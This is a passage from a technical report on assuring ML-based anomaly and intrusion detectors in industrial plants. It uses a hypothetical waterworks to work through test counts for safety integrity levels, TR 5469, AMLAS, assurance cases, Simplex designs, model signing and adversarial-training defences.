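The usual measures of test coverage don't help much either. For an ordinary program, a tester can check that the tests have run every line, which for the controller means trying both sides of the 4.0-metre rule. In a simple neural network, a single input runs every line, because the network does the same arithmetic each time with different numbers.

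This objection is much weaker for simple models. If the learned part is a linear formula with four coefficients, an engineer can compare them with the pump's rated flow and the reservoir's area. Under TR 5469, engineers can treat such a model much like conventional software. Some learned detectors are simple enough for this, which is another reason to try a simple one first.

### How many tests a claim needs

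Without a specification, most of the evidence has to come from testing. Suppose a detector misses a stuck sensor with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a detector this bad would pass them all at most one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

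If a detector has no misses in n trials, the upper bound on p is about 3/n. The table shows this calculation for the upper end of each integrity level.

| Failure probability to rule out | Level it would open | Trials needed, no misses | Trials needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

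The waterworks can't wait for real failures, because its level sensor sticks 0.15 times a year and collecting 29 cases would take nearly 200 years. A vendor with the same detector at 40 such stations would collect 29 cases in about five years, but would need to be confident that the stations are alike.

Staff can stage failures instead by freezing the reported level at random moments, or by inserting frozen readings into the archive and running the detector on them. The archive method gives 299 trials in an afternoon. Each frozen sensor counts as one trial, however many one-minute windows it lasts, and 299 trials from the same dry week are hardly independent. A simulator could supply 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated reservoir. For this reason, TR 5469 calls for developers to compare simulations with physical tests. In Blakely's experiments,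 detection was worse on the real sodium facility than on the simulated plant.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the equivalent for equipment that runs continuously. They were concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for airliners. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing should put the chance of it lasting a further time t at

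$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

From testing alone, a system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running another year without failure. To establish even odds that it will run a billion hours, a tester would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Other evidence can justify more confidence before testing starts, but nearly all the confidence then has to come from that evidence. For example, a tester who runs the system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million only if they already believed that before the test.

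Past success is weaker evidence than vendors tend to suggest. If we again assume no prior opinion, a development method that has worked n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of working next time. If a vendor's last ten detectors all met their targets, the next one has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. This calculation treats all eleven projects as equally difficult, which is probably generous to the vendor.

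A repaired program also needs more testing, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except running the program for a long time again. Retraining a detector replaces all its learned parameters at once, so the count of successful trials should go back to zero. An operator who retrains every three months and wants to claim a failure probability of 1 in 100 needs about 300 trials after each retraining, or 1,200 a year.

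The 1993 argument concerns extreme reliability, and according to the same paper, testing can still support modest goals. For example, 29 trials without a miss would show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least nine out of ten stuck sensors, and the waterworks can run that many.

### When the trials stop being representative

The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble the failures that will occur in operation, in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another.

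Suppose the waterworks stages 299 stuck sensors by freezing the reading, and the cumulative-sum test flags them all. A real sensor can also clog gradually and report a rise of only 7 millimetres a minute when the water is rising by 10. The error of 3 millimetres a minute is under the test's allowance of 4, so the test raises no alarm. If a fifth of real sensor failures are like this, the detector fails on at least one demand in five, even though it passed all 299 staged tests.

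Drift makes old evidence unreliable in the same way. In the worn-pump example, the detector would have raised an alarm in every staged case of a misreported pump while the pump was new, but in none after two years of wear.

Attackers are worse, because they choose the case. An intruder who falsifies the level and the pump state together can defeat the process detector every time, and no number of randomly chosen trials changes that. If the detector misses 1% of faults and one demand in ten comes from such an intruder, the overall failure probability is

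$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109$$

which is too high for SIL 1, although testing seemed to support SIL 2. Nobody knows whether one in ten is realistic for a waterworks. An owner should therefore state a tested failure probability as a figure for faults only, and deal with attackers separately.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, requires designers to consider security during hazard and risk analysis. It sets no other requirements against malicious action and refers readers to other standards. A safety integrity level therefore doesn't establish that a system can withstand an attack.

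### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems by how it is used and how well engineers can verify it. The waterworks' equipment helps illustrate the usage levels.

| Usage level | Meaning | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI inside the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A learned detector that stops the pump at high level |
| A2 | AI inside the safety system without automatic decisions, such as diagnostics | A model that checks the safety system's own sensor |
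| B1, B2 | AI used only while engineers develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions in the result | A model that helps engineers choose the float switch's height |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The process detector's alarm, which may get the pump stopped before the float switch has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The network detector's log, as far as the float switch is concerned |

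Level C includes extra risk reduction whose failure wouldn't make the remaining risk unacceptable. The process detector fits this level as long as the owner doesn't rely on it to make the risk acceptable. If the owner accepts the chance of a dry reservoir only because the detector is assumed to cut it tenfold, the detector's failure would make the remaining risk unacceptable. An assessor should then treat the detector as part of a safety function, even if the owner has changed only the risk calculation.

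The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as more verification or monitoring, to fill the gaps. When ISO and IEC published the report in 2024, no known methods reduced the risk of Class III technology enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, engineers can check the software library that multiplies a network's numbers as ordinary code, while the trained network remains Class II or III.

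The report's example scheme allows Class III technology only at level D. For levels A1 to C, it also assumes that all learning happens during development, so a detector that keeps learning on the gateway doesn't fit those levels, even if it only raises alarms.

Two specialists at the German Institute for Occupational Safety and Health criticised a draft of the scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, objecting that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the equipment is and that the classes depend on compliance with standards that don't yet address AI. The first objection matters less in practice because the integrity level already reflects the danger. The second is harder to answer. An engineer can't look up the class of a small neural network and has to argue for one, and a vendor will naturally argue for Class II.

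#### Where the standards stand

TR 5469 is only informative, but ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry on the German standards body's website, lists the first part, which covers the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will also discuss in general terms how security threats affect the safety of an AI system.

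The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on its new first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition applies. A draft scope from BSI applied the new edition to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It offered no route for Class III software. If that wording survives, designers of Class II safety functions may need TS 22440 before it is finished.

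### AMLAS

Hazard analysis gives the required failure probability, but it doesn't tell a team how to argue that a model meets it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a six-stage method for building that argument. The University of York group had cars, medical devices and factory robots in mind, but the stages also apply to a pump house.

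| Stage | What the team does | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Sets out the safety task given to the model, its surroundings and the system around it | Warn of a stuck level sensor in time for someone to reach the pump |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns the task into measurable performance and robustness | With the pump on, an alarm within 20 minutes nine times in ten, in summer and winter |
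| 3. Data management | Decides what the data must cover and keeps separate sets for development and verification | A full year of readings; the staged failures stay hidden from the developers |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidates and records why it chose one | A neural network against the mass-balance equation |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on the hidden data, with proofs where possible | At least 29 staged failures, of several kinds |
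| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the real system and plans for its errors | Alarms from the gateway all the way to the operator |

Each stage produces evidence and part of the written argument. Teams often have to go back a stage, for example when verification shows that the recordings include no examples of a clogged sensor. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, stresses that a safety argument means little when separated from the system and conditions in which the model works.

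AMLAS sets the order of the work and leaves the utility to judge whether a year of readings is enough and which kinds of sensor failure belong in the hidden test set. A team could complete all six stages with poor answers, but it would have to write them down where a reviewer can see them.

### An assurance case for the reservoir

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the process detector with the cumulative-sum test, the overall claim could be that at least nine times in ten when this station's level sensor sticks, a person learns of it in time to prevent an overflow or a dry reservoir.

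| Part of the claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm within 20 minutes is early enough when the pump is on | Measured filling rate; timed drives to the station | A 75-minute drive in snow |
| The detector flags a stuck sensor in that time | Staged failures spread over a year, all on the present model | Kinds of failure that nobody staged, such as slow clogging |
| The alarm reaches the operator's screen | Monthly test from the gateway onwards; an alert when the gateway goes silent | Gateway and modem, which every alarm uses |
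| The operator acts on it | Unannounced drills | An operator used to ten false alarms a week |
| The test results still apply | Trend of typical scores; new trials after any change of pump, sensor or model | Changes that nobody reports |
| Nobody has tampered with the detector | Closed modem, changed passwords, level readings from the wall gauge | An intruder who controls the gateway |

The overall claim can only be as good as the whole chain. Suppose the detector flags 99% of stuck sensors, the alarm gets through 98% of the time, and the operator responds correctly to 90% of real alarms:

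$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 \approx 0.873$$

The safeguard then fails 12.7% of the time and misses its target, even with an excellent model. A perfect model would lower the failure rate only to 11.8%. If the system phones a second person whenever the first doesn't respond, and this raises the human link's reliability to 95%, the failure rate drops to 7.8% and the safeguard meets its target. The utility would therefore do better to work on the phone list next than on the neural network.

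There is no reliable number for the last row of the table, so the safety case should list tampering as an open risk outside this calculation. It should also list the changes that would invalidate the case, such as a new pump.

### What a robustness proof can add

Trials sample some inputs. A robustness proof covers every input within a stated distance of a given one. Take the minute that scored 5, when the controller reported the running pump as off and the prediction missed by 1.5 centimetres. If someone lowers the reported rise by e centimetres, the alarm stays on as long as

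$$\frac{1.5 - e}{0.3} \ge 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \le 0.3$$

This proves that no change of up to 3 millimetres can silence the alarm for this event. The proof is one line long because the formula is simple.

A neural network takes more work to check. One common method passes a range through the network instead of a single number. For example, a tiny network might have two units, one computing the measured change minus the expected change and the other computing the reverse. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results. If the measured rise is between 0.8 and 1.2 centimetres and the expected change is −0.5, one unit gives between 1.3 and 1.7 and the other gives zero. The output is therefore at least 1.3 and the score at least 4.3, so the alarm is certain.

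The method's bounds are looser when either unit could be active. In a quiet minute, the difference might lie anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. Each unit's output then ranges from 0 to 0.3, so the method gives an upper bound of 0.6 on their sum, although the true maximum is 0.3 because the two units can never be active together. In a deep network, this slack grows from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid the slack by checking each combination of active and inactive units, but 50 units have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good tools rule out most of them early, but the work still grows steeply with network size.

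TR 5469 described scaling such guarantees to large and mixed networks as an open challenge, and formal proof as possible for some parts of an AI system but hardly for all of it. Proof may be more practical for small edge detectors, since a model with a few dozen units is far easier to analyse than one that reads camera images. The proof has to cover the compressed file that runs on the device, because compression changes the model's numerical values.

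For a plant, the bigger limitation is that the proof covers only small changes. Three millimetres is a sensible allowance for ripples and sensor noise, but an intruder logged in to the controller can change the reported level by any amount. The method fits network traffic even less well, because an attacker who delays a message moves it into another time window and may change several inputs a lot at once. The proof would have to cover everything the sender can do, and someone would first have to describe that correctly.

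Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. They also doubted that anyone could put a useful number on the chance that a proof contains a mistake. Proofs are therefore good evidence for only a narrow part of the assurance case, here the claim that ordinary sensor noise won't hide a misreported pump.

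### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks for inputs unlike those the model was trained and tested on, and switches to a simpler system when it finds them. It mainly strengthens the argument from testing, because 299 successful trials support a claim only under similar conditions, and a monitor can detect when conditions are no longer similar.

The simplest monitor is a range check. If the training levels all lay between 3.0 and 4.0 metres, it flags a reading of 4.3. But checking each input separately can miss new combinations. If the pump never ran at three in the morning during training, a reading of 3.5 metres with the pump on at that hour would still pass every range check. TR 5469 warns that simple limits are unlikely to find such gaps when a model has many inputs. Other monitors learn the usual combinations, examine activity inside the network, or compare its output with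 a second model's. Relying on the model's own confidence is risky because classifiers are often wrong with high confidence.

Suppose a tenth of stuck sensors happen in unfamiliar conditions, and the detector misses half of those and 1% of the rest. Overall it misses 5.9%. A monitor that recognises 80% of the unfamiliar cases, and gets someone to check the station each time, brings this down to 1.9%:

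$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.019$$

If the same monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,440 minutes in an ordinary day, the waterworks would get about 14 needless warnings daily, more than the detector itself produces in a week. A learned monitor also needs the same kind of testing as the detector, as the uneven results for CADE showed.

Monitors are useful against drift, new equipment and odd weather, but not against an attacker who replays recorded readings.

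A second learned model is a weaker check than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini explained that independently developed versions tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two detectors each independently miss half of the hardest tenth of cases and none of the others. Each misses 5% overall, and both miss the same 2.5% of cases, not the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all cases. A physical equation or a separate meter is more likely to fail on different cases from the detector.

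### Should a learned model be part of a safety function at all?

Current rules largely support engineers who want to keep trained models out of safety functions. TR 5469 acknowledges that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The evidence needed to justify relying on a model is expensive to gather, and retraining invalidates much of it. A simpler device is often enough. A float switch, for example, has one task, a measurable failure rate, and no training data that an attacker could poison over the network.

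The underlying argument concerns complexity more than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini compared a thermostat made from a metal strip with one run by software, and noted that a hardware device with equally complex behaviour could be just as hard to validate. On that reasoning, a plant should use the simplest device that detects the hazard, which for an overflowing reservoir is a float rather than a neural network.

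Relying only on simple devices is a problem when none of them detects the hazard. Wire loops under a level crossing can sense a car but may miss a person who has fallen, and a camera with a learned detector could catch some of those cases. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a moderately dependable surgical robot could lower risk if the human surgeons it replaced failed often. Similarly, a moderately dependable detector could lower risk where existing safeguards often miss the hazard. Banning the model from safety functions also doesn't stop people from relying on it. An operator who trusts the detector's alarm and stops checking the level readings has made it a safeguard in practice, without the evidence that a formal safety function would have required.

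The opposing side would accept a learned model if an independent safeguard limits the damage from its errors. TR 5469 leans toward this view and favors designs that tolerate a failing model over those that only try to improve it. It describes non-AI backups and supervisors that override unsafe outputs.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right design can make the failure probability easier to assess. Put a complex channel beside one so simple that it may have no design faults at all, and let either of them stop the equipment. On a given demand, the pair fails through a design fault with a probability of at most

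$$\text{chance that the complex channel fails} \times \text{chance that the simple channel has any fault}$$

The waterworks could let the learned detector stop the pump, and add a few lines to the controller that also stop it after it has run for 140 minutes, when the water can't have passed 4.4 metres. If the detector's failure probability is 0.1 and an engineer is 95% sure that the short rule is faultless, multiplying 0.1 by the remaining doubt of 0.05 gives 0.005. This is a tenth of the doubt about the rule alone, and the detector needed only 29 trials to support its figure of 0.1.

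Sharing a relay weakens this result. Both channels use the same one to stop the pump, and if it jams on one demand in 100, the total probability of failure on demand is about 0.015. An attacker can also rewrite the rule in the controller, and then the engineer's 95% figure no longer applies. The float switch avoids both problems because it is wired into the pump's power circuit.

Limits can also be so tight that the learned model adds nothing. According to TR 5469, a model under crude limits may merely imitate the limiter. A human supervisor is not always a safe backup either. In the report's example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because its caution seems pointless.

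The case for using a learned detector is strongest where independent protection is already in place and the detector covers something that protection can't. At the reservoir, the detector would be there to catch a stuck sensor early, and the float switch would still guard against overflow. At the level crossing, the existing signals would stay as they are and the camera could only add a stop. The owner would still have to stage 299 obstructions to support a claim that the camera misses at most 1 in 100, and these would have to include lorries, wheelchairs and fallen cyclists, in daylight, darkness and fog.

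## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost on small devices?

A plant can limit the damage from a bad detector with safeguards outside the model. The float switch in the hypothetical waterworks cuts the pump at 4.5 metres whether an attacker has poisoned the process detector, evaded it or switched it off. These safeguards also use little or none of the gateway's memory, so a small utility should usually buy them before it tries to harden the model.

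### Hard-wired protection

Each hard-wired device guards against one hazard. The float switch does nothing if an attacker keeps the pump off, so the risk assessment favoured adding a low-level switch with its own phone line. Neither switch would help with a wrong dose of chlorine.

These devices need regular tests because a seized float goes unnoticed until the water reaches it. Suppose a float switch seizes 0.02 times a year and staff test it annually. Each failure then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the switch's probability of failure on demand is about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Testing every five years raises that to 0.05.

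Many plants probably haven't checked which attacks their hard-wired devices would withstand. In Christopher's (2025) SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, only 23% said their resilience planning brought cyber risks into plant safety reviews, and 29% said it used cyber-informed engineering to protect the most important functions.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

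Some owners will want a learned model to control equipment, for instance to run the pump when electricity is cheap. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, allows this while keeping a simple, verified controller in reserve. A small program monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe.

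The difficulty is choosing when to switch. Suppose the reservoir must never fall below 2.0 metres. The pump adds 1.5 cubic metres a minute, but on a hot evening customers might use 2.0, so the level would fall by half a centimetre a minute even with the pump running. Over a three-hour peak that is 90 centimetres. If checking the level and starting the pump take another two minutes, during which the water falls by 4 centimetres, the simple controller has to take over at

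$$2.0 + 0.90 + 0.04 = 2.94 \text{ metres}$$

The waterworks' existing rule starts the pump at 3.0 metres, so the learned controller can let the level fall only 6 centimetres further. The owner could set a lower limit at night, when no peak is due, but the decision program would then depend on a clock that someone has to protect.

Simplex protects against a learned controller that behaves badly for any reason, including poisoning. It doesn't protect against a stuck level sensor if both controllers read the same one. The decision program and the simple controller should run on the PLC rather than the gateway, which is easier to break into. An attacker who can rewrite the PLC's program can still remove them, as attackers did with shutdown logic at US sites in 2026. Many PLCs have a physical key switch that blocks program changes, but using it means an engineer must visit the site to make any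 change.

### Limits on what the model may command

Restricting the detector to a few harmless commands uses fewer resources. The waterworks' controller could accept a stop command from the gateway only when the water is above 3.3 metres, return to its own rule after 30 minutes, and accept at most two such commands a day.

The town uses about 720 cubic metres of water a day, which the pump can supply in eight hours. Two half-hour stops a day leave the pump 23 hours to run, so false stops can no longer empty the reservoir. The same few lines of code could also reject any stopping level above 4.2 metres, which would prevent an intruder in the gateway from raising it to 5.0 metres.

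Such limits reduce the damage from false-alarm attacks on a detector that controls equipment. They don't help when the detector misses an event, or against attacks that use an alarm-only detector to target the operator's attention.

### One-way data export

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. A diode between the controller and the gateway would let readings out to the detectors and let nothing back. An intruder in the gateway could still hide an overflow but could no longer cause one by changing the controller's settings.

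Engineers could no longer change those settings from the office. The controller would also get no confirmation that a message had arrived, so it would have to send duplicates. If the link loses one message in 100 at random, sending each reading three times cuts the loss to one reading in a million. Many industrial protocols require a reply, so the plant would need a small computer on each side of the diode to handle the replies.

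A diode does not prevent evasion or poisoning by someone who controls the PLC, because it passes false readings as well as true ones. It also requires extra hardware at every station. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on secure connectivity principles for operational technology*, issued with agencies from six other countries, acknowledges that many plants depend on old equipment not designed for modern connections. The guidance sets goals rather than minimum requirements. A utility that can't afford a diode could configure its firewall to pass only readings, but an intruder with administrator rights on the firewall could undo that.

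### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation covers the widest range of failures, because staff can use it when they no longer trust any of their computers. The waterworks has a hand switch beside the pump, and the float switch still works in manual mode because it is in the power circuit.

At normal levels the pump runs for 100 minutes and rests for 200, so staff have to operate the switch by hand about 19 times in 48 hours. Letting the water swing between 1.0 and 4.0 metres reduces this to six or seven visits, but at the low point the town has only 200 minutes of water left. With that wider range, a utility with ten such stations would need about 64 visits in two days.

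The OT Cyber Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The report argues that US AI security policy should make the ability to keep operating during disruption a central aim. It cites the SANS Institute's finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Another 34% told SANS they were partially capable.

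Forty-eight hours may not be enough, because 42% of the ransomware incidents in the same survey shut down a facility or system for between eight days and three months (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). Some of those systems may not have controlled anything physical, so the share of plants that needed weeks of manual operation may be lower.

Managers are more confident than their staff. In a separate, smaller survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue even if the office network were fully compromised, and 62% expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. But Zorz notes that only 58% of these leaders' organisations require plant managers and frontline operators to attend OT incident drills. In the main survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A utility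 could test its readiness by running a station by hand for a full day with the detectors' alarms hidden from the operator. Hinton reports that 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% never have.

### Protecting the model and its device

An attacker with administrator rights can replace a detector's model. To make this harder, the vendor can sign the model file by using a secret key to compute a short code from it, called a signature. The gateway checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects altered files. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, less than 0.2% of a 40-kilobyte model, and a small 32-bit processor can check one in well under a second.

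The signature should cover the model, the alarm threshold and the version number. Otherwise an intruder could raise the threshold without changing the model, or reinstall an old version with a known weakness. If the signature check fails, the gateway should load the last good copy and alert the control room.

Signing doesn't help if the intruder can replace the program that checks the signature. Secure start-up addresses this with a chain of checks. Code that nobody can rewrite checks the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on down to the model. This requires hardware support that older controllers often lack. It also doesn't detect changes an intruder makes in memory after the device has started, so the gateway still needs a strong password and a closed modem. Neither signing nor secure start-up detects a model that the vendor's staff or a poisoned dataset corrupted before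 the vendor signed it.

An inventory of model components helps when such a problem is discovered. It lists the model's version, training data, software libraries and suppliers, and the stations where it runs. If researchers find a backdoor in an open-source library, the utility can identify the affected gateways in minutes. The inventory takes no space on the device, but it prevents nothing by itself. It can also reveal dependence on one company. When SANS asked respondents what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared, 58% said they would be unable to operate within a year. A learned detector that only its vendor can retrain adds to that dependence.

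#### Checks on new data and new versions

Before retraining, the utility can compare the new recording with independent readings and leave out periods when it suspects an intrusion. After retraining, it can replay a staged event through the new model. In the waterworks, the misreported pump produces a prediction error of 1.5 centimetres. This raises an alarm only if it is at least four times the model's usual error, so the usual error can be at most 0.375 centimetres. A retrained model with a usual error of 0.5 centimetres, as in the poisoning example, would fail this test.

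The comparison has to be with the original recording. If the utility accepted any model whose usual error was no more than 10% above the previous model's, an intruder could raise the error from 0.3 to about 0.4 in three retrainings, each of which would pass. Comparing with the original recording works against broad poisoning and some drift, but it would miss a backdoor.

Staged updates limit how many stations a bad model reaches. A vendor with 200 stations might install a new version at five, where it only writes to a log while the old version continues to raise alarms. The old model produces about ten false alarms a week. If false alarms came at random, the new one would reach 20 in a week by chance about once in 300 weeks, so a count that high is a good reason to stop the rollout. In practice, false alarms come in runs, which makes a high count by chance more likely. The log can't show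 events the new model misses, so the vendor should also test it by replaying staged events.

Rollback means keeping the old model so that the device can return to it. The second copy takes another 40 kilobytes here, and it also protects a sensor that loses power halfway through an update. The device should accept only the immediately preceding version, because allowing a return to any old version would bring back the weakness that the version number is meant to prevent.

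After installation, a drift alarm can track the typical score, which the worn pump pushed from 1 towards 1.3. Tracking it with a running average requires storing only one number, but the alarm won't reveal an attacker who replays old readings.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers add correctly labeled attack inputs to the training data. This doesn't make the model bigger, so the device does no extra work. The drawback is how those inputs affect what else the model learns.

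Ahsan and Liu retrained their detectors on the crafted MQTT messages, odd but harmless, that had caused false alarms. Adding five crafted messages for every 100 ordinary ones was enough for the detectors to classify the crafted ones correctly. In the one detector they examined closely, adding ten per 100 lowered overall accuracy only from 95% to 94%, but changed the results for individual attacks a great deal.

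| Attack | Named correctly before | Named correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Port scanning (searching for open services) | 51% | 0% |
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database) | 92% | 19% |
| Uploading malicious files | 46% | 37% |
| Password guessing | 14% | 89% |

These changes had little effect on overall accuracy because 71% of the test records were harmless and the model continued to recognise nearly all of them. The drop is less serious because the model labelled the port scans as a flood attack and most of the SQL injections as password guessing, so an operator would still have received an alarm. Based on the rounded figures, the model labelled at most about 1% of all attack records as harmless. A wrong label could still send staff to the wrong machine, and it would matter more if the detector automatically blocked some kinds of attack and only logged others.

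Another of the four detectors fell to about 52% accuracy after the same treatment. Ahsan and Liu suspect that its 18 input features were too few. If so, edge devices may be at risk too, since the small models that failed on other networks used 16. The main test used messages crafted the same way as the training messages, so it provides little evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who changes methods.

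### Confusing the attacker

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, December 2025) describes a defence meant to distort what an attacker learns by probing a detector. The defence monitors signals such as response time for sudden changes, then adds small random errors to the traffic measurements that the attacker seems to be probing. For example, a 600-byte packet might reach the detector as 603 bytes. The researchers tested the defence with a random forest on a public collection of office-type traffic.

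| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attacks detected without | Attacks detected with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet probing | 85% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Practising on a substitute model | 25% | 62% | 95% | 42% |
| Searching for the decision boundary | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1% |

With the defence, accuracy rose in all three tests but the share of attacks detected fell. In the probing test, the defended detector was 89.06% accurate, the same as a detector that never raised an alarm, because attacks made up only 10.9% of the 1,314,720 records. The boundary test started from only 100 records, too few to support a firm conclusion. Based on these results, the defence mostly made the detector raise fewer alarms, and an operator of a power or water network would be better off without it.

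None of the attackers knew about the defence. One who did could repeat each probe many times and average out the random errors.

### Choosing a defence for each input

*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, September 2025) trains a second model to choose one of ten defences for each input, because different defences work against different attacks. In the paper's tests on four public datasets with nine attacks, this selector beat the best single defence on every dataset, by 2 to 9 points of F1 averaged over the attacks. On one industrial dataset, the selector scored 61.4, the best single defence 59.5, and the detector without any defence 30.2.

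Their headline improvement of 201% is the average of the percentage gains on each attack in that same industrial dataset. Nearly all of it comes from one attack, where F1 rose from 2.1 to 40.5. The single defence did better on five of the other eight attacks.

The selector also performed poorly on attacks missing from its training. When Chen and colleagues left the attack responsible for the large gain out of training, F1 on that attack fell to 1.0, although scores on the other attacks changed little. They varied attack strength but did not test an attacker who knew about the selector and tried to steer it towards a weak defence.

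Most of the nine attacks came from image research and alter a table's values directly, so the tests are more useful for comparing the defences under artificial attacks than for predicting how they would perform in a plant. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) notes that studies comparing many attacks, models and defences in a common test are still scarce.

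### Ensembles and filters

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. It helps only if an attack that fools one model often fails against the others. If an attacker evades each of three models 30% of the time, independently, a majority vote misses 22% of attacks. If an alarm from any one model is enough, the ensemble misses 2.7%, but false alarms nearly triple, from ten a week with a single model to almost thirty.

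Majority voting makes detection worse when an attack evades most of the models. In the timing experiments, a random forest missed 87% of slow denial-of-service traffic. A majority vote of three independent models with that miss rate would miss 95%. Giving each model different inputs can make them fail in different ways, but a small device may not have many inputs to divide among them.

Filters look for suspicious inputs before the detector scores them. A simple filter checks that a connection's packet count, duration and rate agree. This would catch many of the impossible rows that laboratory attacks produce, but none of the traffic that an attacker really sends. Monitors that look for odd timing catch some of that traffic, but in the same experiments they missed most of it when the change in timing was small.

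*AMDS* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It measures how much a group of models disagrees, how uncertain they are and how unusual the input is, and weights these signals differently for each type of attack. In tests against attackers who knew its full design, it kept 94.4% accuracy, and 4.2% of the attacks succeeded. This is better evidence than either of the 2025 studies offers, but the tests covered only two variants of such an attacker, and *AMDS* does not present the result as a guarantee. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that many earlier defences collapsed when attackers adapted to them.

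### Memory, delay and energy

The defence studies give few measurements that a buyer of a gateway or microcontroller could use. Ennaji and colleagues found that running time rose by at most 6%, from 4.44 to 4.70 seconds, but did not name the device they used. Chen and colleagues' selector took 0.85 to 1.01 milliseconds per input on a server with a 16-core processor and a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Neither study measured energy use.

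The waterworks' network detector scores about 12 connections a second, which leaves 83 milliseconds for each. If the gateway were 50 times slower than that server, the selector would take about 50 milliseconds, or 60% of that time. If the gateway were 100 times slower, the selector couldn't keep up. The process detector has a minute for each window, so delay hardly matters.

Eight of the ten defences behind the selector are separately trained networks. Even at 40 kilobytes each, they would need 320 kilobytes, which easily fits on a gateway but exceeds the 250 kilobytes at the low end of a small device's usual budget. An ensemble of three 40-kilobyte models needs 120 kilobytes, or 240 if the device keeps old copies for rollback. Compression makes more room, and the best measurement of it on real small hardware remains the ESP32 experiment described earlier, which shrank a detector about twelvefold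 without losing accuracy.

Energy is the tightest limit for battery-powered sensors. If a sensor is awake 1% of the time, spends half of that time running the model, and has a battery that lasts five years, a three-model ensemble would keep it awake 2% of the time and halve its battery life. A filter that runs on every input also shortens battery life, in proportion to its running time. Signature checks use almost no energy because the sensor makes them only at start-up and after an update.

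### Which attacks remain

The table sets each safeguard against the attack classes described earlier. Its costs are for the device itself unless it says otherwise.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired switch | Any attack on the model, for one hazard | Other hazards; tampering on site | No computing; regular tests |
| Simplex design | A poisoned or faulty learned controller | Shared sensor; rewritten PLC program | A small program on the PLC |
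| Command limits | False-alarm attacks that stop equipment | Missed events; wasted staff time | A few lines on the PLC |
| One-way link | Settings changed through a hijacked gateway | Evasion; false readings; poisoning | Extra hardware; site visits |
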